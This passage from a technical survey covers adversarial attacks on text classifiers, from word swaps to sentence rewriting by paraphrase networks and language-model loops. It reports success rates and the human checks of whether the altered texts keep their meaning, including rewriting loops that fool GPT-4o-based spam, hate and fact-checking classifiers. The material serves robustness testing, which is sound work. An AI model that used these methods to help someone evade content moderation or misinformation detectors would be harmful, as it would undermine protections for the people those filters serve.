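| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| LeapAttack | 100 | 63.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 26.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Word rules | 10 | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| TextFooler on surrogates | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

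Much of the gap on IMDB comes from the query limit. On an average review, TextFooler runs out of queries before it has deleted each word once. On MR, where 100 queries allow much more of the search, TextFooler fooled a recurrent network on 76.1% of texts and SEP-Attack on 78.5%. SEP-Attack is much better when the victim model allows only a few queries, but the table doesn't show that it beats a search with enough queries. Its lead over the two transfer attacks is more convincing, because they had the same ten tries.

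Three of the paper's tables give a success rate of 93.0% against BERT on Yelp, but the table that tests the parts of the attack gives 99.1%, which is also the IMDB result and probably a copying error. Without the ranking step, success on Yelp was 92.7%, so the step adds 6.4 percentage points if 99.1% is right and 0.3 if 93.0% is. On AG News it adds 0.4 points, or about two texts. Choosing varied weights instead of random ones adds 1.5 points on AG News and, if 93.0% is right, 3.3 on Yelp.

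Overshooting has a clearer effect. When the attack changed only 17.5% of the words before pruning, success fell to 50.2% on AG News and 86.7% on Yelp. Going up to 22.5% added about one point on each dataset.

Retraining BERT on adversarial examples from HotFlip lowered SEP-Attack's success rate from 58.8% to 33.3% on AG News, but only from 99.1% to 85.4% on IMDB. With SHIELD, another defence, the rate was 47.1% on AG News and 97.9% on IMDB.

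Against commercial services, the attack used the same four surrogates and 100 Yelp reviews. It fooled Alibaba's service on 64.1% and Google's on 75.3%. With 100 queries, the best search attack on each service succeeded on 59.8% for Alibaba (LeapAttack) and 37.1% for Google (HQA-Attack). These results are better evidence of transfer than the laboratory results against BERT, because the surrogates and the victim in the laboratory were all classifiers for the same dataset.

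SEP-Attack also fooled three language models that sorted texts into the same categories.

| Language model | Released | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 2023 | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

All three models were old when the paper came out in April 2026, and two of them are small. The results show that edits made on BERT-sized models can carry over to a much larger kind of model, but they can't be used to estimate how often current language models would fail.

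The paper reports no human ratings or similarity scores to show whether the altered texts kept their meaning. Its only limit on the edits is that they can change at most 15% of the words, or about 32 words in an average IMDB review. Its own examples preserve meaning poorly. In one film review, "engaging" became "implicate", "circumstances" became "screenplays" and "good" became "adequate". A news item about an employers' organisation now mentions its "organisms". The success rate for valid adversarial examples could therefore be far below 99.1%.

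### Which attackers these methods imitate

A label-only search with 1,000 queries simulates an attacker who can repeatedly submit almost the same text without consequences. A spammer with a mailbox behind the target filter can do this, and so can anyone who has bought a copy of the product. The tests on Google's service are more artificial because the service returns scores that the attack doesn't use.

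Guo, Zhong and colleagues set low limits of 50 to 150 queries for platforms where each attempt costs money or a run of similar posts attracts attention. TextDecepter was also meant for such platforms, where an attacker sees only whether a comment appears, but its 1,720 queries per long review would be hard to hide there.

SEP-Attack suits an attacker who has a few tries and plenty of time to prepare. An attacker with ten tries still learns ten times whether a text got through. If the attacker can send only one message, the test should count only the candidate that the attack ranks first. The tester should also train the surrogate models on different texts from those used to train the victim model, unless the attacker could plausibly get the same training data.

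## Rewriting whole sentences

Almost every attack so far leaves the structure of the sentence unchanged. *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020) gives an example of a rewrite that changes it. A classifier labeled the headline "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" as World, but labeled the rewrite, "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", as Business. The two headlines mean nearly the same thing, but an attack that swaps synonyms could not produce the second from the first. It would have to replace "Turkey" with "EU", "is" with "puts", "put" with "Turkey" and "EU" with "full", and none of these pairs are synonyms.

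Some of the usual checks do not work for rewritten sentences. Half of the eight positions in the headline hold a different word, far above the 10% or 15% limit used in some word-swap attacks, so word overlap no longer shows whether an edit is acceptable. The requirement to preserve syntax also changes. In a word swap, the new word must have the same part of speech and the sentence must keep its structure. A rewrite from passive to active changes the structure on purpose, so the only syntactic requirement left is that the result is grammatical.

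Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni therefore replace the limit on changed words with two conditions on the rewrite $u$ of a text $x$:

$$\mathrm{ppl}(u) \le \lambda\,\mathrm{ppl}(x), \qquad \cos(R(u), R(x)) \ge \epsilon.$$

Perplexity (ppl) measures how improbable a text's words are, on average, under a language model. If the model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, and with $\lambda = 2$ its rewrite may have a perplexity of up to 40. $R$ is the sum of the word vectors, excluding stop words. A sum ignores word order, so "Turkey puts EU on track for full membership" gets the same similarity score as the correct rewrite. This matters much more when a rewrite can move words than when it keeps them in place.

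### Back-translation and SCPN

The simplest way to reword a sentence automatically is back-translation, which means translating it into another language and back. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to find their replacement rules. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) back-translated sentences through Czech and kept the ten most probable results for each. Most of the changes were to single words, as when "far more pleasurable" became "much more enjoyable".

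Their own method, SCPN, makes the structure change:

1. Collect over 50 million English sentences with their back-translations, and use a parser to work out the grammatical structure of each.
2. Train a network to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the structure of the second.
3. To attack a text, pick a template that gives only the top two levels of the new structure, such as a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
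4. Let a second network fill in the rest of the structure, generate the sentence, and discard it if it is too unlike the original.

With that template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The victim model, a recurrent network, classified the sentiment of the original sentence correctly but misclassified the rewritten one.

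Iyyer and colleagues let each method generate ten paraphrases per text and counted a text as broken if any paraphrase changed a correct prediction. Crowd workers then labelled 100 adversarial examples from each method. SST is the film-review set, and SICK contains pairs of short sentences for inference.

| Test set | Method | Texts broken | Workers' answers that matched the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
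| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 32 label-preserving successes per 100 SST texts for SCPN and 14 for back-translation. On SICK, the figures are 26 and 17. Neither method uses the victim model's scores or learns from its predictions, so the attacker needs only ten labels per text.

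SCPN fails when the template does not suit the sentence. For example, it turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into the question "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" It can also drop important words. Its paraphrase of a review that opened with "moody, heartbreaking" lost both words and much of the praise. In a separate check, people judged that 18.3% of SCPN's outputs were not paraphrases, about the same as for back-translation.

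### Expanding a sentence with modifiers

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original words and makes the sentence longer. The attack parses the sentence to find phrases that can take another modifier, such as a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. A network trained on a large text collection generates the modifiers from lists of random numbers. The attack uses the classifier's confidence to adjust how it draws those numbers until the modifiers change the label. It then returns the successful text with the lowest perplexity.

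One test set, QQP, contains pairs of questions from Quora, and the classifier has to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. If they do, AdvExpander must add the same modifier to both. In one pair, BERT no longer classified the questions as equivalent after "most people" became "most people whom I interviewed" in each. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 91.3% to 44.2% on QQP, a success rate of 52%, and from 92.0% to 16.4% on IMDB, a success rate of 82%.

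Shao and colleagues then asked people to label 200 of the adversarial examples from each set, along with the originals and TextFooler's versions. Three workers judged each text, and the majority decided the label. The workers also rated grammar or naturalness on a three-point scale.

| Texts | QQP: correct label | QQP: grammar | IMDB: correct label | IMDB: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.0% | 2.65 | 88.0% | 2.69 |
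| AdvExpander | 80.0% | 2.39 | 84.5% | 2.65 |
| TextFooler | 71.5% | 2.45 | 84.0% | 2.57 |

Human readers scored 13.5 percentage points lower on QQP with TextFooler's synonyms, but only 4 points lower on IMDB. Shao and colleagues blame poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". One wrong word can change the meaning of a short question, whereas a long review has many other clues to the reviewer's opinion.

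AdvExpander is better at keeping the label than at keeping the meaning. Inserting "whom I interviewed" introduced interviews that the original question didn't mention, and another successful edit added "despite higher fees" to a question about mass emails. A strict judge of meaning would reject both. The stated maximum of 240 queries per QQP text looks too low. It allows 80 queries for each of three insertions, but the search extends up to five versions of the text at once and tests the insertion points beforehand.

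### Sampling rewrites from BERT

A masked language model can rewrite a sentence one word at a time. RewritingSampler, the attack that produced the Turkey headline, repeatedly hides a word and samples a replacement from BERT's predictions, favouring words that keep the sum of the word vectors close to that of the original sentence. Each replacement changes the predictions for the other positions, so the sentence can have a new structure after many passes.

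On AG News, with $\lambda = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.9$, RewritingSampler reduced BERT's accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 66.7% for TextFooler under the same conditions. But the rewrites often changed the facts. A 34–31 football victory became a 21–22 victory, and a 15-month ban on cattle exports to the United States became a 20-year ban on British beef imports. Another rewrite turned the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive into a software maker, and the classifier changed its label from Business to Technology, which fits the new text. The design encourages such errors because, for each label, Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni tuned a separate BERT on texts with all the other labels, which steers the rewrite towards the subject matter of the wrong labels. They report no human ratings.

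Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, added ways to reject and undo bad changes. R&R (rewrite and rollback) hides three neighbouring words at a time and fills the gap with two, three or four new ones. It gives each version a score $C$, with penalties for higher perplexity, for a sentence-encoder similarity below 0.95 and for a correct prediction by the victim. The attack always accepts a new version that scores higher than the current one. If the new version scores lower, the attack accepts it with probability

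$$\alpha = e^{C(\text{new}) - C(\text{current})}.$$

R&R has a 61% chance of accepting a rewrite that lowers the score from −1.0 to −1.5, so the search can pass through a slightly worse sentence on the way to a better one. Every ten steps, R&R restores any original words it can while the victim classifier's answer stays wrong.

The next table shows results against BERT for texts with a similarity of at least 0.95. Label match and similarity are human ratings.

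| Attack | AG News: success | AG News: label match | MR: success | MR: label match | MR: similarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.8% | 0.90 | 26.0% | 0.92 | 3.30 |
| CLARE | 28.8% | 0.93 | 48.4% | 0.74 | 2.44 |
| R&R | 54.1% | 0.99 | 63.4% | 0.85 | 3.48 |

The comparison favours R&R because its score targets the same 0.95 threshold as the test. The threshold and the restoring step also keep many of its edits small. One successful attack only changed "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list". R&R shows that weighing fluency, similarity and misclassification together helps, but it is weaker evidence of how classifiers handle sentences with a very different structure.

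### Training a generator by reinforcement

The attacks above start a new search for every text. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, instead trained a network to write adversarial texts directly. It first learned from 5 million pairs of paraphrases, some with added misspellings. It then practised on the victim model, and training strengthened whatever earned a high reward:

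$$r = R_A + 0.5\,R_S + 0.25\,R_L.$$

$R_A$ is 1 minus the victim's confidence in the correct label, $R_S$ is similarity of meaning and $R_L$ is similarity of spelling. Suppose all three range from 0 to 1. A perfect copy of a text that the victim classifies correctly with 90% confidence scores $0.1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.85$. An unrelated text that reduces this confidence to zero can score 1.0 even if both similarities are zero. With these weights, a large enough drop in the victim's confidence can outweigh a complete loss of meaning.

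The results were better than this calculation might suggest, probably because the first stage of training had taught the generator to paraphrase. It had a success rate of 79.4% against a convolutional network on IMDB and 72.2% against another on AG News. Without the reinforcement stage, its rates were 38.1% and 33.6%, while back-translation through German reached 25.4% and 22.5%. In a check of 100 successful examples, 94.6% of the human labels matched the original label, but the average similarity rating was only 1.916 on a scale from 0 to 3.

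The generator also misspells words, so these rates do not measure only meaning-preserving rewrites. Once trained, the generator can attack a new text without a search, but training it requires many outputs from the victim classifier, and an update to that classifier may make the training obsolete.

### Language-model rewrites on the BODEGA benchmark

A large language model can paraphrase without any special training, and much of the work on using one for attacks targets misinformation classifiers. The common benchmark is BODEGA, from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023). It has four tasks with two labels each: recognising propaganda, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads and identifying hyperpartisan news articles. For every altered text, BODEGA multiplies three numbers:

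$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}.$$

The BODEGA score is the product of three numbers: confusion, semantic similarity and character similarity. Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. A neural model estimates semantic similarity, and character similarity is calculated from edit distance. Character similarity lowers the score of a rewritten sentence even if the meaning is preserved. For example, a rewrite that changes the label scores 0.45 if its semantic similarity is 0.9 and its character similarity is 0.5. A single word swap that changes the label, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.98, scores 0.78, although its meaning is further from the original. A tester who uses BODEGA to judge rewrites should therefore report the three numbers separately.

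TREPAT, the attack in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, splits a text into short fragments and asks a language model for five rewordings of each. One version submits the rewordings whole, while the full version breaks them into small edits. For example, it extracts "rise of" → "surge in", "is resulting in" → "has caused" and "discontent" → "unease" from a rewording of a sentence about food prices. It then searches for the combination of edits that most lowers the target classifier's confidence, keeping the five best versions of the text at each step. Prompts that asked for a more formal or informal style generally worked better than a plain request to paraphrase.

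The table shows the share of texts on which each attack changed a BERT classifier's label, with a limit of 50 queries per text.

| Task | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, small edits | TREPAT, whole rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

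On the long news articles, BERT-ATTACK used up its 50 queries ranking words and never tried a replacement. A version that skips the ranking and picks words at random reached 11.0%, so the ranking accounts for only part of the gap. Full rewordings changed more labels than small edits on every task, but they strayed further from the original. On the propaganda task, their semantic similarity to the original was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for small edits.

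Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful adversarial texts, one from TREPAT and one from the best word-swap attack for that task and victim classifier, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT for meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. For naturalness, they chose it in 52.5% of propaganda cases and 59.4% of hyperpartisan ones, but in only 40.5% of fact-checking cases. These preferences show which attack is better but don't measure how many of its texts are valid.

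The examples explain the split on fact-checking. TREPAT produced the clumsy "an american 1986 american movie", while BERT-ATTACK changed the year of the film to 1987, which reads well but makes a different claim. TREPAT also turned "sleipnir has eight legs" into "sleipnir has eight hooves!", whereas BERT-ATTACK changed the mythical horse's number of legs to six. The language models also often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which don't suit propaganda or rumours.

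Word-level attacks remain very effective when the attacker can make many queries. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 99% on BODEGA with an attack that replaces and deletes words. An earlier version of BeamAttack, limited to 50 queries, succeeded on 10.1% of the fact-checking texts and none of the hyperpartisan articles. In the TREPAT experiments, it became competitive only at 250 queries.

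### Rewriting until the label flips

TREPAT relies on confidence scores, but a language model can also work from labels alone. In their 2025 attack, Dynamic Deceptor, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, give separate jobs to several instances of a language model:

1. One explains why the victim gave the text its label.
2. A second turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
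3. A third follows the instructions.
4. A fourth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original.
5. If the label has not changed or the similarity is too low, the result goes back to the earlier instances for another attempt, up to eight rounds in all.

A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, drops the first two jobs and only tells the rewriting model whether it fooled the victim and met the similarity limit. The victims were also language models, prompted to act as classifiers. These are the success rates against GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

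| Task | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% |

PromptAttack, an earlier method, asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without this feedback. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in the same tests, so a single request for a paraphrase is a weak test. The detailed feedback mattered much less, except on text-message spam, and cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for the static version.

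These success rates depend on a language model's similarity scores, which can be wrong. When Llama 3 70B did all the jobs, the static attack beat the dynamic one on spam, 74.0% to 63.5%. But when Sultana and colleagues read the results, they found many texts that were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, even though the similarity checker had scored them highly. The rate for hateful posts also needs particular caution, because a politer version of an insult may no longer be hateful.

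*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to systems that look up evidence for a claim and then judge whether it is true. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the first one's instructions after each failure. Each rewrite must meet a similarity threshold and pass checks that its central assertion is unchanged and that it is grammatical and readable. The attacker sees only "true" or "false" and has ten queries.

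The attack succeeded on 20.0% to 40.3% of claims against three systems based on modern language models. It succeeded on 97.0% against an older system that finds evidence by matching words. Without the second model's revisions, the rate on the modern systems was 14.6% to 35.9%, so most of the successes came from the rewriting itself. The revisions helped most against the most robust systems, adding as much as 10.2 percentage points.

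Word-level attacks such as TextFooler reached at most 3.9% on the modern systems, but they were at a disadvantage because they need confidence scores. Bethany and colleagues therefore ran them on surrogate models and transferred the results to the real targets. The gap shows that rewriting suits an attacker who gets ten yes-or-no answers from the target. It doesn't show that rewriting would beat a word-level search that had the target's confidence scores.

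Claims are also easy to change by accident. Bethany and colleagues built a defence against convoluted sentences and hedging, which suggests that successful rewrites used both. Hedging can turn a false claim into a true one. "The mayor took bribes" may be false even when "some residents believe the mayor took bribes" is true, so a fact-checker that accepts the second sentence has made no mistake. A check that the central assertion is unchanged should therefore compare how strongly the two versions state it, as well as who did what.

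Besides these two designs, attackers can mutate a text repeatedly or use feedback from fact-checking. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists both among current ways to fool fake-news detectors.

### When to add rewriting to a test

The best reason to run both kinds of attack is that they find different failures. Shao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if either of two methods fooled BERT. On QQP, combining BERT-ATTACK with TextFooler left BERT with 32.8% accuracy, while combining BERT-ATTACK with AdvExpander left it with 22.7%. They also attacked a simple network trained to withstand word substitutions. On IMDB, it kept 10.0% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary convolutional network. Under AdvExpander, it kept only 6.6%, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary network, a weakness that a test limited to word swaps would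 have missed.

Rewriting whole sentences is most useful for testing a classifier that its developers have already hardened against synonym attacks. It also belongs in any test of a spam filter or misinformation detector, because people trying to evade these systems can also use a language model. It is especially valuable when texts are long and the attacker can query the classifier only a few times.

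Rewriting whole sentences usually takes more computation than substituting words. R&R works on 50 copies of a text for up to 200 steps, which could mean 10,000 queries. It took 15.8 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 0.45 seconds for TextFooler. Methods that use language models to rewrite and judge a text in a loop need several model calls per round.

Word substitution should still come first in most tests, because its edits are easier to inspect and to compare between classifiers. The tester can then run a language-model loop on the texts where word substitution failed, and report the loop's successes separately. For each successful rewrite, a judge other than the rewriting model should list the statements in both versions and look for any that the rewrite added, dropped or hedged. In fact-checking, where one altered detail can change the correct label, no rewrite should count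 as a success until a person has confirmed it.

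## Checking with people whether meaning and grammar survived

An attack's filters determine which texts it returns, but human readers are needed to establish whether those texts are valid. Their judgments depend a good deal on what the tester asks them. TextFooler is the best example because several teams have had people rate its output.

### Similar texts and preserved meaning

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they asked two native speakers of English to compare 100 altered MR sentences with the originals and call each pair similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. The answers, scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, averaged 0.91. The judges' labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. They rated the grammar of the altered sentences 4.01 out of 5, slightly below the 4.22 for the originals.

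Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples per test set, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues had set 4, or "agree", as the minimum for preserved meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.37 on MR and 3.28 across MR, IMDB and Yelp, which is close to "not sure". The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

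On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating of 3.37 out of 5 becomes $(3.37-1)/4 = 0.59$, far below 0.91. Morris and colleagues explain that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the few changed words reverse the meaning. In one MR review, TextFooler turned "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals". A judge could call the two versions similar because most of the sentence is the same, but the changes clearly don't preserve the meaning.

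The wording of the question is probably not the only cause of the gap. Jin and colleagues used texts that fooled a recurrent network, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT. Highlighting also draws attention to every bad replacement. Judges can be strict even when the question contains the word "similar". Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, asked five fluent English speakers whether the two versions had a similar meaning. The speakers accepted only 43 of 100 film-review sentences altered by TextFooler. Asking about meaning rather than about the texts in general may matter more than avoiding the word "similar".

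### Grammar errors and suspicion

Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool to count grammar errors before and after each attack. The count rose for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many of the errors were ones that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 cases to 294. The wrong verb form after words like "can't", as in "i can't compares", rose from 25 to 328.

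They also mixed original and altered MR sentences and asked workers whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure covers both kinds of text, so it does not mean that they caught 69.2% of the altered ones:

| Text | Judged real | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers about originals | 814 | 186 |
| 1,000 answers about altered texts | 430 | 570 |

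The workers recognised an altered text 57.0% of the time and wrongly suspected an original 18.6% of the time. If they had seen only altered texts, a tester could not tell how much of the 57.0% came from a general tendency to suspect any text.

### Raising the thresholds until judges agreed

Morris and colleagues then looked for filters that would satisfy the judges. They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to choose a minimum word-vector cosine of 0.9, up from TextFooler's 0.5. With that minimum, they generated 100 altered texts at each of five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.

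These two thresholds and the LanguageTool check define TextFooler-Adj. The attack measures sentence similarity with a version of BERT trained for that purpose, so its threshold of 0.98 is not on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.878. The next table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Measure | Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 | TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
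| | TextFooler-Adj | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Texts with new grammar errors | TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
| | TextFooler-Adj | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| | TextFooler-Adj | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The zeros are expected because the attack uses the same grammar checker that counts the errors. People were also worse at telling the new texts from real ones, with accuracy on MR falling from 69.2% to 58.8%. In the review where TextFooler had replaced "clever bits" with "clever smithereens", TextFooler-Adj chose "clever traits".

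To find out which constraint reduced the success rate most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Word-vector threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Sentence-similarity threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word-vector threshold blocked the most attacks on all three test sets. The grammar check made a difference of about one percentage point or less, which means that few of the edits that passed both similarity thresholds contained errors that LanguageTool recognises. Nobody rated the texts from these partial versions, so the table doesn't show which constraint does the most to preserve meaning.

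An attack can also average 4 while producing many bad texts. If half the examples score 5 and half score 3, the attack meets the standard even though judges are unsure about the ones that score 3. A tester should therefore apply the minimum score to each text and report the share of texts that reach it.

The thresholds also reject good edits. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found replacements that judges accepted at word and sentence similarities well below 0.9 and 0.98. The figure for IMDB therefore fell to 13.9% both because the attack stopped producing many invalid examples and because it lost some valid ones. The lower figure is not the share of reviews for which a valid adversarial example exists.

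### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers about individual word replacements instead of complete texts. For each of four attacks on BERT, they collected 100 word pairs without context and another 100 within a window of 11 words. Workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserves meaning on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average without context | Average with context | Rated above 5 with context |
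|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS lost more than a point when workers saw the surrounding words, which exposed its wrong-sense synonyms.

From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many complete adversarial examples are valid. They required every replacement in a text to be acceptable and calculated

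$$P(\text{valid}) = \sum_i p(i)\,q^{\,i},$$

where $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that changed $i$ words. For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24. A text with one replacement then has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with five has a 0.08% chance. The sum came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, with the other two attacks in between. This is the source of the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the examples do not preserve meaning.

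The estimate treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes it too high, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But the assumption can also make the estimate too low. If good replacements tend to occur in the same texts, more texts will contain only good ones. With two replacements per text and $q=0.24$, the share of valid texts is 5.8% under independence, but without that assumption it could be anywhere up to 24%. The study has no ratings of whole texts, which would show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

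The study provides stronger evidence on how much TextFooler gains from the gradual drift its sentence check allows. Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original text instead of the previous version, and then raised the thresholds.

| Version of TextFooler | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same thresholds, always compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
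| Word cosine 0.7, sentence cosine 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word cosine 0.8, sentence cosine 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Preventing the drift removed 60 percentage points on AG News without any change to the thresholds. (The Yelp reviews in this test had fewer than 80 words.)

Hauser and colleagues also trained BERT on texts in which they had randomly replaced up to 40% of the words with counter-fitted neighbours. This cut the published attack's success rate to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. They then had the model classify eight randomly reworded versions of each adversarial example and added up the scores, which lowered the success rates to 3.9% and 4.4%. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who queries the complete system might do better, because the attack had searched against the model without this last step.

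The evidence supports the conclusion that most of TextFooler's published successes against BERT depend on loose constraints, which is weaker than the title's claim that BERT is robust. Even the strictest version in the table fooled ordinary BERT on 7.5% and 11.1% of texts, and a search with better candidates than counter-fitted neighbours could find more successful attacks.

### What the discard rates count

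Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler against RoBERTa and had five judges rate 100 successful examples per test set, as whole texts, on a scale from 1 to 4. A text passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. The table also shows results with their own sentence encoder, the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE), in place of the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

| Test set | Success with USE | Judges accepted | Success with SPE | Judges accepted |
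|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27 of 100 | 68.3% | 45 of 100 |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 39 of 100 | 65.6% | 70 of 100 |
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% | 43 of 100 | 89.0% | 69 of 100 |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 8 of 100 | 87.4% | 42 of 100 |

The accepted counts are calculated from the published success rates before and after the human check. The paper's abstract advises discarding "up to 70%" of adversarial examples, but the judges rejected 92% of the Yelp examples. Yelp reviews are the longest texts in the test, so the attack changes more words in each and is more likely to spoil the meaning.

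SPE averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled data such as reviews or emotional messages. This helps it separate sentences with opposite meanings. USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, while SPE gives them 0.63. SPE's training data included Yelp reviews and film-review sentences, which may have helped it on the last two test sets, but it also did better on the tweets. Even with SPE, the judges rejected 30% to 58% of the examples, so a better encoder reduces but does not remove the need for human judges.

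A discard rate can also include texts that no person ever saw. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark built from 14 attack methods and states that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But according to the paper's breakdown for word-level attacks, crowd workers saw only the examples that fooled two further models and changed no more than 15% of the words. Five workers then labeled each remaining example, and at least four had to agree on the original label.

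| Task | Removed automatically | Removed by people | Kept | People's rejections, as a share of what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Equivalent questions (QQP) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

An example that fails to fool a second model may or may not be valid. The last column measures validity. People still rejected more than half of the examples that reached them.

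Part of that rejection would happen with unaltered texts as well. On ordinary SST-2 sentences, a single qualified worker chose the correct label 89.2% of the time. If five such workers make mistakes independently, the chance that at least four are right is

$$0.892^5 + 5 \times 0.892^4 \times 0.108 = 0.91,$$

so the rule would discard about 9% of the originals. On MNLI, where a worker was right 80.4% of the time, it would discard about 25%. These are rough figures, since workers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult texts, but they show why originals should go through the same procedure.

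Wang and colleagues also measured agreement among the workers with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of judges who agree about a text, averaged over all texts, and $P_e$ is the share expected if they answered at random with the same overall frequencies. With two equally common labels, $P_e$ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.26 means that pairs of judges agree 63% of the time. Before the human filtering, kappa was 0.26 for altered SST-2 texts and 0.74 for ordinary ones, so the edits had made the sentiment much less clear. After it, kappa for the altered texts rose to 0.52, partly because the filter had removed the texts on which workers disagreed.

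### Nine attacks and 378 readers

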